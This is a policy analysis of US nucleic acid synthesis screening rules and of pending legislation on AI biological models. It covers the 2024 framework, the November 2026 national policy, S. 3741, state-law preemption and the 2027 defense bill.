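DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and within a few years private groups had written screening software for DNA companies (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, which they updated in 2017 (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*).

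ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a researcher who wants to make one protein from the smallpox virus. The virus's genetic sequence is public, so she can copy the part she needs and send it to a supplier.

The supplier checks who the customer is and whether she has a plausible reason to buy DNA, such as a job at a known research institute. It also uses software to compare the sequence she ordered with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Her sequence would count as a "sequence of concern", the specialist term for a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to one of these pathogens or toxins.

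A supplier may still fill an order that produces a match, because vaccine researchers often have good reasons to order pieces of dangerous viruses. The supplier's staff ask what the DNA is for and who will use it, then fill, delay or reject the order. They may also report it to the authorities. The supplier keeps a record so that investigators can later trace who bought what. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarizes 2023 guidance in which the health department recommended that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern verify the recipient and record the transfer.

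Some of these steps are easier to test than others. An examiner can give the software a set of known sequences and count how many it flags. But EBRC (2025) told the government that customer checks, follow-up, reporting and record-keeping either lacked measurable standards or could not yet be assessed. This matters for new AI designs, which may not resemble anything in the database. Customer checks may be the best protection against such designs because they do not depend on the sequence, yet they are among the hardest parts of screening to measure.

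### The 2024 framework

The Biden White House published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, describing screening as "an effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. The framework set the funding condition that Biden's 2023 order had called for. It covered purchases of the machines that make DNA and RNA as well as the molecules themselves, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.

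In a checklist for suppliers, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) summarized the framework as six required actions: declare compliance, screen orders, screen customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect computer systems. Suppliers could choose or write their own screening software but were supposed to apply NIST's standards where they existed. The software examined each order in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the single letters of DNA or RNA.

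The framework's main weakness was that it relied on suppliers to certify their own compliance. A careless company could declare that it complied, and a university buyer had no good way to tell it from a careful one.

A stricter stage of the framework was due on 13 October 2026. According to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), suppliers would then have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. That is the right standard for AI designs, but it is hard to apply because software can measure resemblance much more easily than it can predict function. The government had promised guidance but had not issued any by 2 October. The White House replaced the framework just over three weeks after the stricter stage was due.

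### The November 2026 policy

The *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* covers anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers", according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The health department will publish a list of these suppliers with help from the Agriculture Department, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

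To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep its screening records and customer correspondence for at least eight years.

Much of the work falls to NIST, which has to write the standards for screening and verification and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers to see what gets past them. These tests are the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, because a buyer will no longer have to trust a supplier's own declaration. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the change real progress. But he doubts that NIST has the money to do so much so quickly.

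The policy is also stricter about benchtop machines. The 2024 framework covered their sale. Under the policy, a new machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, and laboratories may use one offline only in limited cases and under conditions that NIST has verified. Machines already in laboratories are a weak point because, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes, the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange them but does not require it.

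The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so full enforcement begins in October 2027. As of early December 2026, universities are still preparing for the purchasing rules.

The penalties are largely those of the July policy on dangerous experiments, including the loss of federal funding and possible fraud cases. According to NTI, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control where their laboratories order DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety staff.

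#### Enforcement and shared data

The AI Action Plan of 2025 called for enforcement instead of voluntary promises, and for a way for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers. The new policy largely provides that enforcement for buyers with federal money. It also improves the flow of information to the government, because verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve.

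Reports to the FBI do not give suppliers access to each other's data, however, and Esvelt still worries that a buyer could split a dangerous order among several suppliers. Suppliers might address this by using the same screener, which could compare their orders if privacy rules and contracts allowed it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends expanding the American industry of independent screening companies, though for broader reasons.

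#### Where the duties fall

The Congressional Research Service reads the policy as placing responsibility on suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily on the developers" of biological design tools or the AI models behind them. A university that trains a DNA model will therefore have to be careful where it buys DNA, but neither this policy nor the July research policy requires it to test the model or tell anyone about it.

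### Who can still buy without screening

Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. The White House wants agencies to carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may well screen everyone, because running two systems would be awkward. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can charge less than competitors that screen.

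Foreign suppliers are another problem. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis companies are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. American grantees are not allowed to use uncertified foreign suppliers, but buyers without federal funding are.

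American rules may still have some influence abroad, because foreign companies that want to sell to American universities will need certification. Hopkins thinks such market requirements could spread screening without a treaty. That seems plausible for large exporters but is less likely for small suppliers that sell only locally, and an attacker may need only one such supplier.

Gronvall objects that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence. Screening does not cover those methods, and a rule on models would cover them only if the person had used a model to plan the work. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak.

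### The bill to cover every supplier

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require DNA orders to be screened regardless of federal funding. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules on screening. Suppliers would have to check both their orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

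According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the duty would apply to every company that sells to American customers, and auditors and adversarial testers would check whether suppliers complied. PolicyRisk's third-party summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, adds that suppliers would support a privacy-protecting way to detect split orders. It lists maximum civil penalties of $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organization.

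The bill would also give the White House 90 days to assess federal oversight of biological risks. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, trace this assessment partly to the biotechnology commission's call for clearer responsibility. The assessment could in principle include recommendations for AI models, but the bill's screening duties would apply to DNA suppliers.

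S. 3741 has not become law. Its sponsors introduced it on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. On 12 November NTI was still urging lawmakers to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. Sponsors would first have to reintroduce both bills in that Congress.

NTI wants the merged bill to apply to suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whether their customers are American or foreign. Commerce would issue rules within one year and review them every two years. NIST would test screeners on both AI-designed and natural sequences.

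#### The June open letter

Mandatory screening of DNA orders has broader support than most proposals in this field. Scientists, technology executives and former White House officials asked Congress to require it in an open letter of 3 June 2026, published in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Some members of the suppliers' own consortium also signed.

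The signatories wanted one set of rules for all suppliers and makers of synthesis equipment, with records that would let investigators trace an order. They argued that AI may weaken the "knowledge barriers" that have kept most people from obtaining biological weapons. They called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive safeguards.

The AI executives who signed the letter were asking Congress to regulate another industry. ChinaTalk observes that screening mainly burdens DNA suppliers and costs model developers little, so the executives' signatures should be treated cautiously as evidence that screening is enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have also called for binding rules on AI developers, however, so it would be unfair to read the letter as an attempt to avoid regulation. The suppliers' support is stronger evidence that the rules are workable, because suppliers would have to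 follow them. Suppliers would also benefit from a universal rule, which would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

### What screening can and cannot replace

A large advantage of screening over any rule on models is that it applies wherever the buyer got the design. The supplier runs the same check on an order whether the design came from Evo 2, a stolen copy of a private model, a Chinese model or a textbook. Duties on American developers would miss an attacker who used a foreign or already downloaded model, or who copied a known virus from a public database without using AI.

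Few biological models have documented safeguards, so for many designs the DNA supplier may be the first person or company able to object. Screening also stops people from getting the material, whereas the 2023 executive order only required developers to report information to the government. If Congress could pass only one measure, mandatory screening of all DNA orders would probably prevent more harm than reviving that reporting requirement.

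But the reporting duty was meant to inform officials about the models themselves. A supplier sees a sequence and a customer, and usually does not know whether a model was involved. The table compares what the government could learn from universal screening and from duties on developers.

| What officials might want to know | Screening of all DNA orders | Duties on model developers |
|---|---|---|
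| Is someone buying DNA from a known dangerous pathogen? | Yes, if the supplier's software recognizes the sequence | No |
| Is the buyer a legitimate researcher? | Often, through the customer check | Only if the developer also checks its users |
| Did an attacker who used no AI order dangerous DNA? | Often | No |
| Who is training a powerful biological model, and on what data? | No | Yes, if they must report it |
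| Which safeguards does the model have, and who holds its weights? | No | Yes, if they must report it |
| Is someone repeatedly asking a model for dangerous designs? | Not until they order DNA | Possibly, if the developer runs the model and watches how people use it |
| Can a new model produce designs that suppliers would miss? | Only if testers get access to the model or its designs | Yes, if the duty includes this test |

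The last row matters most to whether screening can replace rules on models, because screening software has to keep up with the models. The Congressional Research Service cites a NIST warning that current tools might not detect some new AI-designed sequences. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, screening software missed some AI-redesigned protein sequences in computer-based tests published in *Science* in October 2025, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. The researchers did not show that the missed designs would have been dangerous.

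Supporters of screening can take this as good news, because outsiders found a flaw and companies fixed it quickly without any rule on models. Under the new policy NIST could do the same more systematically, because it will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test every verified screener. One correction to the shared list could improve screening at many suppliers.

However, the fix depended on researchers who had the design tools, looked for the problem and warned the companies. NIST can do this itself with an open model, but a company that trains a better model privately doesn't have to let NIST test it or even disclose that it exists. Suppliers might then learn what the model can do only after someone has used it. Screening would work better if developers of the few most capable models had to test whether the models' designs get past it and report the results confidentially to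 NIST. Because CAISI is part of NIST, the people testing models and the people testing screeners could exchange results without a new agency.

A duty of this kind would be much narrower than a license to train models. Unlike voluntary agreements, it would still require a definition of the models it covers. However, ChinaTalk argues that a biosecurity system can work 99.9 percent of the time and still fail catastrophically if a single capable attacker finds the gap, which weighs against relying on goodwill.

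Screening could therefore reasonably replace strict controls on who may train or publish a model, provided that it covers everyone and keeps improving. It does not cover everyone now, and it cannot replace information about the models. Suppose an investor-funded start-up trains a model on virus genomes and orders DNA based on the model's designs from a supplier with no federally funded customers. Neither the July research policy nor the November screening policy requires anyone to check the order unless it involves a pathogen or toxin on the government's control list. No federal rule requires the start-up to report the model.

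## Can executive policy last without a statute?

Congress could close that gap with a law, but the White House has relied on policies that a president can issue and withdraw alone. Supporters of this approach value the freedom to change policy. If Congress had put the 10^23 threshold into a statute in 2023, the threshold might still bind developers today, even though later evidence suggests that training compute is a poor guide to a biological model's danger.

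Critics reply that developers, universities and DNA suppliers cannot plan around rules that may end with a presidency. The November 2026 screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, and the next president takes office in January 2029. A company that redesigns its DNA synthesizers to comply can therefore count on only about 15 months of full enforcement before a new president could cancel the policy.

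### Missed deadlines and what applied meanwhile

Biden's 2023 order lasted less than 15 months. Trump's Executive Order 14292, signed on 5 May 2025, set short deadlines for its replacement policies, and officials missed them by a wide margin.

| What the order asked for | Due | What happened | What applied in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy on dangerous research | 2 September 2025 | OSTP approved it on 20 July 2026, more than 10 months late | A freeze on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |
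| Revised DNA screening framework | 3 August 2025 | The White House released a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late | The 2024 framework, under which suppliers certified themselves |
| Strategy for privately funded research | 1 November 2025 | In July 2026 a working group was still considering what laws might be needed | No general federal oversight |

For researchers, the delay prolonged a freeze that should have lasted about four months. NIH kept it in place even after the new policy came out in July 2026. A tuberculosis group whose project NIH paused in mid-2025 could lose more than a year, even if the new policy allowed its work. Universities with projects outside the freeze were left with a 2024 policy that the president had told OSTP to revise or replace, and NIH had withdrawn its notice on how to apply it.

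The delay kept DNA suppliers under a weak rule for longer, one that no presidential order had supported between January and May 2025. The framework's stricter stage was due in October 2026, but the White House had already decided to rewrite the rule. A supplier that waited to buy better software for that stage probably lost little compared with a competitor that bought it early.

Agencies miss deadlines set by Congress too, so a statute would not necessarily have made officials act faster. But someone harmed by a missed statutory deadline can sometimes sue, and a judge can order the agency to act. Executive orders normally state that they give outsiders no right to enforce them in court.

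### An executive policy that survived

The Treasury's limits on investment in Chinese AI also began with a Biden order, but Trump kept them and Congress later wrote the program into law. An executive policy can therefore outlast a presidency if the next president wants it, and both presidents wanted to keep American money and expertise out of Chinese AI. They disagreed about reporting duties for American developers, so Trump ended those on his first day.

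Turning a policy into a regulation protects it somewhat, but less than a statute would. For example, the Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Rule and later decided not to enforce it.

### What a statute can add

An executive order can use only powers Congress has already granted, while a statute can create new ones. Congress could, for example, extend the July policy's ban on dangerous experiments to private laboratories.

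Congress can also set penalties for people who have no federal grants to lose, as the Senate's DNA screening bill would.

Funding is another reason to involve Congress. A president can give NIST new work, as the November policy does, but only Congress can increase its budget. A statute authorizing the work would not guarantee the money either, because Congress normally authorizes a program in one law and funds it in another.

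A president can enforce a law weakly but cannot revoke it by executive order. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could write the July and November policies into law, draft alternatives, or leave the subject to the executive branch and oversee its work. Writing the policies into law unchanged would make them last longer, but it still would not require anyone to report a biological model.

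### Updating a definition

A law can last without permanently defining which models it covers. Congress can put the duty in the statute and give an agency more or less freedom to change the definition.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could change the threshold of 10^26 operations only if Congress approved the new definition by joint resolution. If the department's scientists found that DNA models trained with 10^24 operations also needed testing, they would send Congress a new definition, both chambers would have to pass the same resolution, and the president would have to sign it. If the Senate ran out of time to vote, developers of those models would remain exempt.

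This clause makes sense because the definition determines who could face heavy fines, and voters can remove a senator more easily than an official.

Congress could instead let a new definition take effect unless legislators vote to block it. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, most new agency rules already stand unless Congress cancels them by joint resolution. If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill used that procedure, a lower threshold for biological models could take effect without a vote.

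The COINS Act lets the Treasury set most technical limits on foreign investment, and the Treasury proposed dropping its compute thresholds less than two years after they took effect. The White House took 18 months to replace the DNA screening framework, so an agency working under a statute need not be much slower than officials working under an executive order.

A law on biological models could similarly require developers to report the most capable models. It could also direct the agency to consider training data and test results as well as compute, and to review the definition every two years. Congress would have to grant this power clearly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

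### Attempts to override state AI laws

The administration and its allies have repeatedly tried to preempt, or override, state AI laws, some of which require large developers to plan for biological risks.

Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). MeriTalk reported that later that year negotiators left preemption, which Trump supported, out of the annual defense bill.

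On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order could not repeal state laws. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. Colorado's law mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, so the statement has little direct bearing on biological risk.

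Political pressure may have achieved more than either legal argument. A 2026 Utah bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate's Republican leader opposing it.

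#### The FRONTIER Act

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bipartisan House draft that followed in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

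As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. State frontier laws address biological risk mainly through these duties. The word "new" might protect California's existing law, but states probably could not add similar duties later. Companies above the threshold would have federal duties instead.

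Specialized biological models could end up covered by neither federal nor state rules. Evo 2's developer, for example, would have no duties under the federal bill. If courts read "developers" broadly, the bill would also bar states from requiring that developer to disclose risks or report incidents. No state law currently requires it to do either.

Trahan has since changed course, releasing a summary on 19 November of a new version with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. A state duty to report biological models below the federal threshold would probably survive, because it would protect people more than the federal law. Trahan has not published the full text, and it is unclear who would decide which of two different laws is more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she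 may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

Industry's main argument is that a company should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argued at a December panel that conflicting laws can be especially costly for small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern is reasonable for AI rules in general, but it does not apply well to California's frontier law, whose heaviest duties fall only on large companies.

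Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. An engineered epidemic would be one example. He objected to stopping states from acting for three years while the technology changes, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is strongest where federal law would remove a state's duty without replacing it, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would for biological models.

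### The end of the 119th Congress

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the DNA screening bills, the biological data bills and the FRONTIER Act would all need sponsors to reintroduce them under new numbers. Committees can reuse what they learned, but the formal process starts again.

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require, and Trump can veto what they pass. More than two dozen House members have joined a new bipartisan caucus that plans to help write AI bills. But few stand-alone AI bills become law. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August by the law firm Steptoe, includes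 only one enacted law, on sexual deepfakes.

#### The 2027 defense bill

The annual defense bill offers a better chance of a statute. Last year's included the COINS Act and a section on biological data for AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 245 ("Biological data for artificial intelligence")*). This year, Section 1654 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would require the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI, and would bar the department from buying AI models inconsistent with that framework, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026).

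This rule would be statutory and would matter to companies that sell to the military. Congress would require the Secretary to have a framework, which the Secretary could update without a new law. NSCEB's summary refers to "artificial intelligence models" without excluding specialized ones, so the framework might cover a protein-design model that the Pentagon wanted to buy. The ban would apply only to purchases, so a developer with no military customers could ignore it.

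Section 882 of the Senate bill would have the Secretary stop certain organizations that work with the department from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to "foreign entities of concern". That could include model weights, depending on how the department defined the information.

The House bill probably has no equivalent to section 1654. NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) lists provisions from the House committee's version, including a pilot program for automated laboratories, but none on the biosecurity risks of AI models. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists two of the biological data bills, the SCALE Biology Act and America's Living Library Act, among the amendments members submitted, but the House may not have adopted them.

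*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate had only its committee's version. In early December the final text is still unsettled. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over total defense spending and possible renewed military action against Iran. Lawmakers also want to add limits on exports of AI chips. Section 1654 can become law only if the negotiators keep it and both chambers pass the final bill before 3 January. Otherwise it will lapse too, and its supporters will have to persuade committees under new leadership.
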